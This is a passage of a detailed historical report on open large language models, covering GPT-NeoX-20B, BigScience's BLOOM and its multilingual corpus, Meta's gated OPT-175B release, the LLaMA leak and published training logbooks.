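The larger figure is more likely to be right. The paper's full list of settings also gives 150,000 steps, the charts in the public training log (Weights & Biases' *GPT-NeoX 20B Pretraining*) run past step 140,000, and EleutherAI offered 150 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 steps. The 400 billion figure may be a loose recollection or a mix-up with GPT-J's figure. With either figure, training the model took less than a fifth of GPT-3's compute.

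The GPUs performed more operations than this formula gives. Black and colleagues report 117 trillion operations per second on each GPU, which comes to about 7.4 × 10^22 operations across all the GPUs over 1,830 hours. Most of the difference is probably repeated work, since the group saved memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them later.

The paper also mistakenly gives two values for the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters. Anyone trying to repeat the run needs to know which is right. Black and colleagues could not feasibly test different values, so they chose one between the rates that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The text gives the result as 0.97 × 10^−5, but the list of settings gives 9.7 × 10^−5. The second must be correct, because only it lies between OpenAI's two rates,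 10 × 10^−5 and 6 × 10^−5.

### How good was GPT-NeoX-20B?

To compare models, EleutherAI wrote the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program that runs the same tests on downloaded models and on those accessed through an API. On multiple-choice tests, it usually calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, instead of having the model generate an answer.

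Black and colleagues compared GPT-NeoX-20B mainly with FairSeq 13B, a model that researchers at Meta had released a few weeks earlier. Theirs did better on 22 of 32 tests and worse on four, with the other six too close to call. These are some of the zero-shot scores in the paper, as percentages:

| Test | GPT-J | FairSeq 13B | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 70.9 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
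| HellaSwag (most sensible continuation) | 51.8 | 55.4 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 64.0 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 69.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 75.2 | 76.9 | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 34.0 | 34.5 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0 | 27.0 | 25.9 | 40.9 |

The 22 wins overstate the model's ability at ordinary language tasks. The paper reports zero-shot scores for both models on 16 language tests. GPT-NeoX-20B scored higher on eight, lower on seven and the same on one, and the differences were often very small. This is a modest result for a model with about 50% more parameters than the other. HellaSwag was its weakest test, and Black and colleagues could not explain why. They first suspected that the Pile contained too little ordinary prose, but their models did well on LAMBADA, a similar test.

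GPT-NeoX-20B was better at science and arithmetic. It got 57% of two-digit additions right, while GPT-J got 24% and Curie, an OpenAI model of about GPT-J's size, got less than 3%. On two-digit subtraction it beat the full GPT-3, 68% to 58%. Black and colleagues thought the equations in the Pile were responsible. They warned that the higher scores might not mean better reasoning, because other researchers had found that GPT-J did best on the sums that appeared most often in its training text.

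They also called GPT-NeoX-20B a "particularly powerful few-shot reasoner". With five worked examples in the prompt, its average score rose by 5.98 percentage points, compared with 1.83 for FairSeq 13B. But on the 15 ordinary language tests for which the paper gives scores with and without examples, it gained only about 0.2 points on average, so most of the improvement probably came from tests of arithmetic and academic knowledge.

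### The merging bug and the MMLU scores

Many people nevertheless came away thinking that GPT-NeoX-20B was a disappointment. In its February 2022 announcement, EleutherAI wrote that the model did worse than FairSeq 13B on standard language tests. EleutherAI then found a bug in the code that merged the pieces of the model from different GPUs into one file. The merged copy performed worse than the original, so Black and colleagues used the unmerged weights for the scores in their paper. EleutherAI later said it still heard from people who remembered the first results.

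The bug doesn't explain every test on which GPT-NeoX-20B trailed, though. The retrospective cites HellaSwag as one where the model had only seemed to be behind, but the model is still behind on it in the paper. The table in EleutherAI's announcement now has the same LAMBADA and HellaSwag scores for GPT-NeoX-20B as the paper, and FairSeq 13B still has the higher average over the table's seven tests, 50.4% to 49.3%. The table also lists GPT-J's HellaSwag score as 36.5% instead of 51.8%. This looks like a copying error, since 36.5% is GPT-J's score on a different test in the paper.

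Even without bugs, small choices in how to run a test can change a score a great deal. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored 64.3% on TriviaQA with no examples, but it scored 40.9% on EleutherAI's harness. Black and colleagues had worded their prompts slightly differently from OpenAI.

The group found a more striking case in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on dozens of subjects. The usual method is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. When EleutherAI compared the full answers instead, such as "Branch of the thyrocervical trunk" in place of "C", scores rose by about as much as the difference between a model with 6.7 billion parameters and one with 175 billion. A model may have learned something about the right answer without having learned to connect it with a letter.

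Black and colleagues reported that GPT-NeoX-20B did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU with five examples. But they could not afford to run GPT-3 on the five-example test, so they copied its scores from the researchers who had created MMLU. Some or all of the lead could therefore come from a difference in scoring. When EleutherAI tested both models with no examples, GPT-3 scored 33.4% and GPT-NeoX-20B scored 29.0%, while random guessing would get 25%.

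On 9 February 2022, EleutherAI published the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B, which anyone with two high-end gaming graphics cards could run. It also offered the 150 checkpoints from training to anyone who emailed, but had received no serious requests by the time of its second retrospective.

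## How did BigScience organise a thousand researchers to build BLOOM?

While EleutherAI waited for GPUs in 2021, BigScience, a larger group, got access to them from the French state. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, had been talking since late 2020 with Stéphane Requena of GENCI, the public body that owns the supercomputer Jean Zay, and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the centre that operates it. Jean Zay had almost 2,700 GPUs. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the three soon settled on training a language model with around 100 billion parameters. French research agencies granted computing time worth about €3 million, and Hugging Face coordinated the BigScience workshop, which began in May 2021.

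BigScience meant to release its model from the start. Akiki and colleagues objected that companies were training large language models privately, without oversight from other researchers or the people the models might harm. In *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022), Hugging Face argued that universities, non-profits and small companies could hardly study such models while a few industrial laboratories held the resources and the rights. BigScience's main paper, *BLOOM* (2024), adds that most large models had been trained mainly on English text. Public money strengthened the case for release, and keeping the model private would have been awkward because the request for computing time had named openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's values. Concerns about AI takeover and the futility of secrecy had little to do with the decision.

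### Thirty working groups and a charter

The figure of a thousand researchers refers to people who registered. More than 1,200 did so, but Akiki and colleagues could trace contributions to the published results from only 365 of them. They counted 38 countries among the 308 contributors whose location they knew, while Hugging Face's announcement had given more than 70 for the whole workshop.

The organisers began with ten working groups and ended with 30, on subjects such as model design, engineering, data, evaluation, law and ethics. Participants could join several groups and start new ones. The groups' chairs held a call every two weeks, and the workshop tried to decide by consensus among the people who were affected or knew the subject. This was slow, and the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period. Some groups had to work at the same time even though one needed the other's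 results first. When a deadline approached, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to the work. It also employed two programme managers for the workshop, one full-time.

Participants wrote an ethical charter together and adopted it through a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for the discussions. The charter commits them to inclusivity, diversity, openness, reproducibility and responsibility. They deliberately ranked none of these values above the others. That made it easier for people from different traditions to sign, but it left them without a rule for cases where the values conflict. For example, openness was a reason to publish the training text, but responsibility was sometimes a reason to withhold it.

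BigScience worked less openly than EleutherAI, which used a public Discord server. BigScience held most of its discussions on Hugging Face's Slack, which Phang and colleagues describe as invitation-only. But it let people read its working documents by default and published the training logs during the run. Outsiders could therefore check much of BigScience's work but couldn't easily follow the arguments behind it.

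Inviting participants, however, helped BigScience's organisers reach the regions they wanted to include. They approached national libraries, universities and grassroots groups there while the project's goals could still change, whereas EleutherAI depended on whoever turned up.

### How speakers chose the training text

BigScience's training corpus, ROOTS, holds 1.6 terabytes of text from 498 datasets, in 46 natural languages (counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately) and 13 programming languages. The organisers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. On the advice of language communities, they widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they promised to choose sources and guide the processing. This rule presumably explains why the corpus includes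 Basque but not German, Russian or Japanese.

The volunteers found many of the sources at online hackathons in late 2021. *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (2022) describes sessions of one to six hours, some of them with Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, Machine Learning Tokyo and LatinX in AI. Participants catalogued 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language or group of languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that 62% of ROOTS came from sources that people had picked, which included the catalogued sources, websites that participants suggested and code from GitHub. The code is less varied than BigScience intended, because a bug left only files under GPL open-source licences.

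The other 38% came from OSCAR, a collection of pages from Common Crawl. BigScience included it to make its results comparable with those of earlier models, which had relied on the same kind of text, and because its other sources left it about a third short of the text it needed. Fluent speakers set the filters for each language. They tried to keep text written by people for people and remove spam, without judging content or grammar. The filters removed 5% of the Basque pages and 49% of the Bengali ones. Contributors kept their lists of flagged words narrow and aimed them at pornographic spam, because a broader list used for an earlier corpus had removed text by gay and Black American writers.

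BigScience also wanted the people who had written or owned the text to have a say in its use. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) proposes an international network for this, in which organisations would host data under agreements stating what others may do with it. BigScience did not have time to set up the network before training, so it asked some providers, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission. It also kept the sources separate so that it could treat each according to its licence and privacy risks. It released 223 of the 498 datasets to people who accept the charter, and invited researchers to apply for access to the whole corpus.

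BigScience's approach was more careful than EleutherAI's approach to the Pile, but it left out most of the people whose writing was in the data. Laurençon and colleagues concede that it is nearly impossible to identify everyone whose writing is in a web crawl and ask for their consent. BigScience automatically removed email addresses, phone numbers and similar details from the OSCAR text, but Laurençon and colleagues call this process far from exhaustive.

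### The experiments behind the design

The group that designed the model did not have enough compute to compare full-size versions, so it trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and averaged their zero-shot scores on 27 English tests, where guessing would average 33.3% (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*).

| Choice | Option | Average score (%) |
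|---|---|---|
| Position method | None | 41.2 |
| | Learned vectors, as in GPT-3 | 41.7 |
| | Rotary, as in GPT-J | 41.5 |
| | ALiBi | 43.7 |
| Extra normalisation of the token vectors | Without | 43.5 |
| | With | 42.2 |
| Language of the training text | English only | 41.7 |
| | 13 languages | 38.6 |

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) won clearly, and BigScience used it. The method adds nothing to the token vectors and doesn't rotate them. The program calculates the usual attention score from a query and a key, then subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between the two tokens:

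score(m, n) = (W_q x_m)ᵀ (W_k x_n) / √d − s_h (m − n)

Here m is the position of the token whose vector the model is updating, and n is the position of an earlier token. Each layer of BLOOM has 112 heads that make this calculation in parallel, and head h has a fixed slope s_h = 2^(−8h/112). The program then uses an exponential function to turn the scores into weights. In the first head, where the slope is about 0.95, each extra token of distance cuts a token's weight by more than half, other things being equal. In the last head the slope is 1/256, so a token 100 places back keeps about two-thirds of its weight. Some heads therefore use mainly nearby words, while others can use the whole passage.

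BigScience adopted the extra normalisation even though it lowered the score. In a trial with a 104-billion-parameter model, the prediction error had repeatedly shot up and not recovered, and rescaling the vectors entering the first layer made training much steadier. But the trial ran on older GPUs and used float16, a number format that cannot hold very large values. The final run used newer GPUs and bfloat16, which can. The *BLOOM* paper accepts that the new format may have made the normalisation unnecessary, in which case the model lost some accuracy without any benefit.

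The experiments' results at 1.3 billion parameters also may not hold for a model more than 100 times as large. Other researchers found that models' internal behaviour begins to change at about 6.7 billion parameters.

BigScience chose the model's size to fit its computing budget. The scaling laws it used, which predict the best size for a given amount of compute, suggested 392 billion parameters and only 165 billion tokens. Le Scao and colleagues wanted 300 to 400 billion tokens so that the rarer languages would get enough text, which limited the model to 160 to 200 billion parameters. They compared the speed of 20 designs and chose one with 70 layers and 176 billion parameters. New results from DeepMind then suggested 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens for the same budget. BigScience could hardly have trained on that many tokens, since ROOTS contains about 341 billion.

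### The training run

BigScience trained BLOOM on 384 GPUs, according to the *BLOOM* paper, though InfoQ's *BigScience Releases 176B Parameter AI Language Model BLOOM* gives 416. Le Scao and colleagues explain that BigScience had 52 servers with eight Nvidia A100s each, or 416 GPUs, but trained the model on 48 of them and kept four in reserve in case others failed.

The run lasted 117 days, from 11 March to 6 July 2022, and its engineers published a chronicle of it. The model went through ROOTS once and then, because of DeepMind's findings, through another 25 billion tokens of repeated text, for a total of 366 billion:

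6 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 23% more than GPT-3, so BLOOM is a GPT-3-scale model by compute as well as by size.

BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022 with a model card and a Responsible AI License that forbids certain uses. A study of its carbon emissions appeared later that year. Hugging Face said it was also releasing checkpoints and the values needed to continue training "for the first time", although EleutherAI had already done this for the much smaller GPT-J. Wolf said that running BLOOM required eight 80-gigabyte A100s or, with a slower method, a machine with 300 gigabytes of disk space. BigScience also released five smaller versions, with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters.

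### How good was BLOOM in English?

The *BLOOM* paper uses part of SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, to compare BLOOM with Meta's OPT-175B, a model of almost the same size trained mostly on English. BLOOM was generally behind when the prompt contained no worked example, but with one example it was ahead on four tests and level on the others. The paper suggests that training on many languages did not hold back BLOOM's English. The evidence for this is weak, because on most of these tests both models averaged about what guessing would get.

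HELM, a benchmark by Liang and colleagues, gives a better comparison. They tested 28 models in English with five examples in the prompt, and BLOOM came tenth for accuracy, behind OPT-175B, the original GPT-3 and even the 66-billion-parameter OPT, but ahead of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. This fits the small-scale experiments, in which a multilingual model lost about three points in English. Only 30% of ROOTS is English, so BLOOM was trained on much less English than GPT-3.

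BLOOM solved 15.5% of the programming problems in the HumanEval test on the first attempt. GPT-NeoX-20B solved 15.4% with about a ninth of the parameters, and Codex, a 12-billion-parameter OpenAI model for code, solved 28.8%.

### How good was it in other languages?

BLOOM's results in other languages depended heavily on how much of its training text was in each language. The table shows translation scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. BLOOM's prompt included one worked example. M2M-100 is an older model trained specifically to translate, and the version here has only 615 million parameters.

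| Language | Text in ROOTS (GB) | Into English: BLOOM | Into English: M2M-100 | From English: BLOOM | From English: M2M-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 208 | 45.6 | 37.2 | 45.0 | 42.0 |
| Arabic | 75 | 40.3 | 25.5 | 28.2 | 17.9 |
| Hindi | 25 | 35.1 | 27.9 | 27.2 | 28.1 |
| Bengali | 19 | 29.9 | 22.9 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| Swahili | 0.24 | 37.4 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| Yoruba | 0.09 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

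BLOOM translated well for a model with no special training in translation, but mainly into English. It was much worse at translating into Swahili than from it, and it could barely translate Yoruba. Between Swahili and Yoruba it scored about 1 in both directions. The *BLOOM* paper attributes these poor results to having fewer than 50,000 tokens of each language. That figure can't be right, because the paper's own table lists 236 megabytes of Swahili and 90 of Yoruba, which must be millions of tokens.

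Most of the other African languages had far less. The 22 languages in ROOTS's African category make up almost half of the total number of languages but supply only about 0.4 gigabytes, or less than 0.03% of the text. Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, which is shorter than most novels. The count of 46 languages therefore overstates what BLOOM could do.

BigScience also tested whether the model's internal vectors contained grammatical information, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Researchers trained a simple classifier to predict these features from the vectors. Results were worst for Bengali, Wolof and Yoruba. For Yoruba, the full-size BLOOM scored 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.43 from random guessing.

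However, BLOOM benefited from similarities between languages. It translated fairly well from Galician, which was not in ROOTS but closely resembles Portuguese. Larger models also coped better with many languages. In Le Scao and colleagues' experiments, models with under a billion parameters got worse at Malayalam, Odia and Telugu towards the end of training, while the largest model they tried kept improving in every language.

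### BLOOMZ

BLOOM was poor at following instructions without examples, so BigScience fine-tuned it on a collection of tasks with written instructions, such as answering questions, summarising and translating. The collection, xP3, covers the same 46 languages as ROOTS. Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, called the result BLOOMZ. They tested it on types of task that they had left out of the fine-tuning, and compared it with mT0, which they had made in the same way from a Google model with 13 billion parameters. The scores are averages over several languages, with the instructions in English:

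| Test | Guessing (%) | BLOOMZ (%) | mT0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 33 | 53.0 | 48.2 |
| XCOPA (the likelier cause or effect) | 50 | 72.5 | 81.4 |
| XStoryCloze (the right ending for a story) | 50 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| XWinograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 60.1 | 70.5 |

BLOOM's averages had been close to chance, so the improvement was large. Even fine-tuning on English tasks alone raised scores in other languages. But mT0 did better on three of the four tests with less than a tenth of the parameters. Sutawika and colleagues attributed this to mT0's different design and its longer training, on a trillion tokens.

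BLOOMZ also worked best with English instructions. When volunteers translated the XNLI instructions into the language of each test, its score fell from 53.0% to 40.4%. A version fine-tuned on machine-translated instructions as well scored 43.9% with the volunteers' translations, but its score with English instructions dropped to 49.0%. XNLI and XCOPA scores were higher in languages with a lot of text in ROOTS. Because most of the fine-tuning answers were short, BLOOMZ wrote programs with 70% fewer characters than BLOOM's and solved fewer HumanEval problems at the first attempt (12.1%, compared with 15.5% for BLOOM).

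### Did so many participants make a better model?

Akiki and colleagues, who took part in the workshop, write that a much smaller group could have trained a multilingual model by filtering an existing web collection. They defend the wider effort on the grounds that it let people from different fields and countries shape the project and produced at least 16 papers besides those on ROOTS and BLOOM.

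It is hard to tell whether the hand-picked sources improved BLOOM's scores. In the small-scale experiments, a model trained on the Pile, which mixes sources, averaged 42.8%, and one trained on the English part of OSCAR averaged 41.7%. But a model trained on C4, a web collection filtered more heavily than OSCAR, also averaged 42.8%. Le Scao and colleagues did not include ROOTS in this comparison.

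The speakers' work on filtering probably helped, since earlier multilingual collections assembled without such help had turned out very different from what their makers intended. But speakers could not find text that nobody had digitised, and this limited the African-language data more than any choice the workshop made. On HELM, BLOOM ranked fifth of 28 models for fairness, but was average for bias and slightly more toxic than average. These results don't show that a charter and a diverse membership made the model noticeably better behaved. Participation did more to improve the documentation of the data and people's control over what went into it.

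Only 24 participants answered a survey at the end of the project, and they were probably among the more committed. They were mostly pleased, rating cooperation within their groups highly but communication between groups much lower. Some disliked the dominance of English or found it hard to catch up after joining late, and most wanted more steering. Nearly 70% said they would join a follow-up project.

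Akiki and colleagues also regret some consequences of never setting up a legal entity. This let participants join without much paperwork, but BigScience could not pay them or buy data licences. They doubt the project would have achieved as much without Hugging Face's staff. The public collaboration therefore depended on a company, much as EleutherAI depended on donated hardware.

After the release, researchers used BLOOM mainly to build other models. Sutawika and colleagues mention projects that trained it further in Traditional Chinese and added new languages to BLOOMZ. BigScience turned two of the smaller versions into tools for searching and comparing texts in many languages, and the larger one set records on several tests. Some participants went on to BigCode, which applied the workshop's methods to models for programming, and others to BigLAM, a project on data from libraries, archives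 and museums.

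## Who was given Meta's OPT-175B, and why was it gated?

Two months before BigScience published BLOOM, Meta released OPT-175B, a model of almost the same size, but gave the weights only to applicants it approved. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) introduced it as the largest of the OPT (Open Pretrained Transformer) models, a family meant to match GPT-3. From 3 May 2022, anyone could download seven of the smaller models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. One with 66 billion followed later that month, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* (2022).

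Meta accepted applications from academics, people at government and civil society organisations, and industry research laboratories. According to *GPT-Free*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, military researchers and people who work with biometric or surveillance data could not have the model. Meta did not gate the training code or the team's logbook. Sameer Singh, who studies language models at the University of California, Irvine, thought the logbook might be more useful to researchers than the model, according to UC Irvine's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI*.

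### Meta's reasons

In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) complained that only a few rich laboratories had full access to the largest models. They wanted the whole research community to define harm, bias and toxicity, which it could do only with models to study. Sharing the weights would also spare other groups the expense and emissions of training their own. They estimated OPT-175B's emissions at 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about twice that with trial runs and downtime, and cited an estimate of 500 tonnes for GPT-3.

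These reasons for releasing the model would support an open release just as well. Meta restricted access to prevent commercial use, for which Zhang and colleagues called the technology "premature". They hoped that researchers would measure the model's limits before companies built products on it. Meta also said in its announcement that the noncommercial licence was meant to "prevent misuse".

It makes sense to study a model before selling it, but a noncommercial licence allows that without an application form. Meta released the smaller OPT models under the same licence as OPT-175B, and anyone could download them. A better argument for the form is that it keeps out people who would ignore a licence, though Zhang and colleagues don't make that argument.

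The OPT paper doesn't explain why Meta drew the line between 66 billion and 175 billion parameters, and it cites evidence that a model's abilities can change abruptly at sizes far below 175 billion. On the HELM benchmark, the ungated 66-billion-parameter OPT was more accurate than BLOOM, so gating OPT-175B withheld less capability than its size suggests.

### Was OPT-175B more toxic than GPT-3?

Meta found some problems with OPT-175B before releasing it. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Davinci, the version of GPT-3 in OpenAI's API. One of their tests, RealToxicityPrompts, measures how often a model continues a piece of text with something toxic. They had the model continue each of 10,000 prompts 25 times and estimated how likely each continuation was to be toxic. OPT-175B had a higher toxicity rate than Davinci or Google's PaLM, and all three models' rates rose as the prompts became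 more toxic.

Another test, CrowS-Pairs, consists of pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype about a group. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so a model with no preference would score 50. OPT-175B did worse than GPT-3 in seven of the nine categories, including race, gender and age. The two models tied on disability, and OPT-175B did better on religion.

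The results on other tests were more mixed:

| Test | Better score | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | Lower | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| StereoSet, preference for stereotypes | Lower | 60.8 | 59.9 |
| StereoSet, combined with language ability | Higher | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Detecting hate speech, no examples | Higher | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| Detecting hate speech, several examples and three possible answers | Higher | 0.672 | 0.812 |

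Zhang and colleagues suspected that OPT-175B was both toxic and good at detecting hate speech for the same reason. Much of its training text came from unmoderated Reddit discussions, where it could learn to recognise abuse and to write it. They also warned that OpenAI's API might include safety controls that the original GPT-3 lacked, which could help explain the hate-speech scores. Such controls could equally have made GPT-3 look less toxic than it would without them.

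Meta could have made OPT-175B safer, for example by fine-tuning it on selected conversations, but Zhang and colleagues left out such measures because their main goal was to replicate GPT-3. On a test of replies to unsafe messages, where lower is better, OPT-175B scored 0.567, while BlenderBot 1, an older chatbot that Meta had fine-tuned this way, scored 0.250. OPT-175B was therefore useful for research on toxicity but poorly suited to public use. The smaller models were trained on the same text and probably behaved similarly, but Meta did not gate them.

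### How the gate worked

Applicants filled in an online form. Meta (2022) gave priority to those who linked to their earlier publications, used an email address from a university or an industry research laboratory, and described in detail what they wanted to do with the model. Staff then checked by hand whether the information in each request was accurate and consistent. If they approved the request, Meta sent a link for downloading the weights.

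According to Alpa, a project that makes software for running large models, the downloaded weights came in 992 files, which matches the number of GPUs Meta used to train the model. To use them with Alpa's software, a user had to merge the files into one, which took up to 700 gigabytes of working memory, and then convert the result.

By 26 July 2022, twelve weeks after the announcement, more than 4,500 "individuals and institutions" had requested access to OPT-175B. Meta had given access to 668 "entities" in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry research laboratories. It did not say what the other 290 or so were.

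The 668 admitted entities equal about 15% of the 4,500 requests, but this is not really an acceptance rate. If ten people at one university applied separately, Meta may have counted ten requests but only one admitted entity, so the share of applicants who got the model could be higher. Meta was also admitting people gradually, so some of the others were probably still waiting, and it published no figure for refusals.

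### Whom did the gate favour?

The priority rules favored established researchers. Meta had invited people from government and civil society to apply, but an address at a ministry or a charity did not meet the second criterion, and many people there have no publications to link to, so their applications got lower priority. This fits poorly with Meta's hope of bringing "more voices" into the debate about harm, since that debate usually leaves out people outside universities and companies.

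Hardware requirements narrowed the group further. *GPT-Free* quotes Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, who said he would love to use OPT-175B but "few research labs actually have the infrastructure". Meta had reduced the requirement to 16 V100s, an older type of GPU, but that is still more than most university groups have to spare. A fully open release would not have solved this problem, as BLOOM's users soon found.

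### What did people do with the model?

In July 2022 Meta listed eleven kinds of work for which researchers had requested the model. They included designing proteins, proving lemmas, compressing data, analysing clinical records and translating languages for which little text exists. Only two, moderating online platforms and analysing bias in survey interviews, had much to do with social harm, and the second may be more about bias in the interviews than in OPT-175B. Meta had gated the model so that researchers would study its limits, yet most of this work would use the model as a tool. However, the list describes plans, and Meta chose what to include.

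The published work included some of the scrutiny Meta had asked for, such as the HELM tests and BigScience's comparison with BLOOM. Outsiders could measure the model themselves instead of relying on Meta's scores. Engineers also used it to develop cheaper ways of running large models. For example, Alpa's software could spread OPT-175B over 22 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each, which many institutions already owned.

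Some of these engineers put the model on public websites. Alpa's *Free, Unlimited OPT-175B Text Generation* invited amateurs to try it and warned that "no safety measures are in place". Alpa ran the service on computers from the Sky Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. In September 2022 another software project, Colossal-AI, offered OPT-175B "without any registration whatsoever", as Synced's *Using State-Of-The-Art AI Models for Free* (2022) advertised.

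Within five months, anyone with a web browser could generate text with OPT-175B, while Meta was still checking applicants' publications. Meta's gate therefore did much less to control who used the model than who had a copy of it. Like API users, these visitors could not look inside the model, but they could use it to produce spam or abuse, at least in small amounts. Because the service required no registration, there were no accounts to close, unlike with OpenAI's API.

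### The LLaMA leak

Meta used almost the same procedure for its next family of language models. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, repeats much of the OPT announcement, including the noncommercial licence and the list of eligible groups. Meta again decided on applications case by case, this time for all four models, which had between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters.

A week later, on Friday 3 March, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The developer Shawn Presser described what happened next in an interview transcript posted as shawwn (2023). While downloading the leaked files, he found among them the link that Meta had apparently sent to an approved applicant. Anyone could still use it, so he downloaded LLaMA directly from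 Meta's servers and told others how to do the same. Meta disabled the link within two hours. Presser decided to get round this, and about 90 minutes later he had put up his own copy.

Meta's manual check could not prevent this, because it tested whether applicants were real researchers, not whether they would keep the files to themselves. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta also asked the software site GitHub to remove a copy on copyright grounds. By then many people had the weights, and a takedown notice could not delete the copies on their computers.

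Vice called this the first public leak of a large technology company's own AI model. If so, the gate around OPT-175B had held for ten months. One likely reason is that fewer people had the weights. The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta gave LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers. If each recipient independently has a probability p of leaking the files, the chance that at least one of n recipients does so is:

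1 − (1 − p)^n

If each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model, the chance of a leak is about 49% with 668 recipients and 98% with 4,000. The comparison is rough, since an "entity" that received OPT-175B could include many people, and some of the 4,000 researchers may not have had LLaMA when it leaked. But it shows why careful vetting becomes less useful as a developer admits more people.

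LLaMA was also in greater demand than OPT-175B, which put much more pressure on LLaMA's access restrictions. It matched or beat GPT-3 on many tests, and its smallest version was easier to run, needing only about 14 gigabytes for its weights, compared with 350 for OPT-175B. ChatGPT had come out three months earlier, and Meta eventually received more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA.

### Was the gate worth having?

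A Meta spokesperson defended the procedure after the leak, saying that it let the company "balance responsibility and openness". There is a reasonable case for gating. It gives researchers the weights, which an API does not, while keeping out casual users. It also lets a developer start with a small group and stop sending links if somebody finds a serious flaw. The developer also knows who has the files. Presser thought that Meta could identify the leaker by comparing the link in the torrent with its records, and the risk of being caught may deter some people from leaking.

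One careless or determined recipient can permanently undo gated access by leaking the model. After LLaMA leaked, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". Members of the public who followed the rules still couldn't get LLaMA easily, but it was "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". This is a strong objection to relying on a gate for a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but a weaker one to gating OPT-175B, because a leak would have left Meta roughly where an open release would have.

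In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak of LLaMA (U.S. Senate (2023)). They accepted that full access to a model allows research that closed systems make difficult, but argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, and whether it had considered an API or a "sandbox", in which researchers would work with the model on Meta's own computers.

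A sandbox would have suited OPT-175B well because it would have helped people like Sap, who lacked the hardware to run the model, while keeping the weights with Meta. But Meta would have had to pay for the computers, and it could have watched or cut off researchers whose findings embarrassed it. EleutherAI had objected to company-controlled access for much the same reason.

Meta, by contrast, released Llama 2 for commercial as well as research use on 18 July 2023. According to Fortune (2024), Zuckerberg made the decision himself after hearing from both sides. Fourteen months earlier, Zhang and colleagues had called commercial use premature. Meta (2023) now argued that an open approach was "safer", because many more developers could find and fix problems. Meta had also done more to prepare this release, building chat versions that its staff and outside testers tried to provoke into harmful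 answers. It also published the base model's weights.

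## What do the published training logbooks show?

Meta restricted access to OPT-175B's weights but published its 114-page logbook, along with other notes and the training code. The engineers on call wrote the logbook as they worked. A reader recommended it in *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a post on a forum for machine learning students, and described months of round-the-clock work by nine people.

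BigScience let the public follow BLOOM's training through live charts and a Twitter feed, and gave an address for questions. It also uploaded the main log every hour, according to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms. Its engineers wrote chronicles of the run, the preparations for it, and the 104-billion-parameter trial that had failed the year before.

Papers usually leave out such material. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because teams can't properly test changes they make mid-run. To find out what a change did, a team would have to train the model again without it, which costs too much at this size. Zhang and colleagues published their improvised decisions anyway, hoping others would find better ones. Meta also wanted to disclose how much human work a large run takes when the hardware or the training becomes unstable.

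### OPT-175B's false starts and broken machines

OPT's first author, Susan Zhang, described the project in a talk in December 2022. According to unofficial notes by Teague (2022), in *Has It Trained Yet?*, five engineers had about 1,000 GPUs for three months. They calculated that training would take 33 days without interruptions, which left about two months to design and tune the model. They spent the first month on about ten false starts. Run 11 used their best guesses, but training was still unstable by run 12.

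EleutherAI had argued that GPT-3's paper made it straightforward to build a similar model. Meta's engineers still found it difficult, even though they had that paper, their laboratory's experience with smaller models and a cluster that very few groups could afford. The logbook is therefore good evidence that practical knowledge was scarce. Publishing it also spread that knowledge, because any company with enough GPUs could now read about Meta's mistakes before training its own model.

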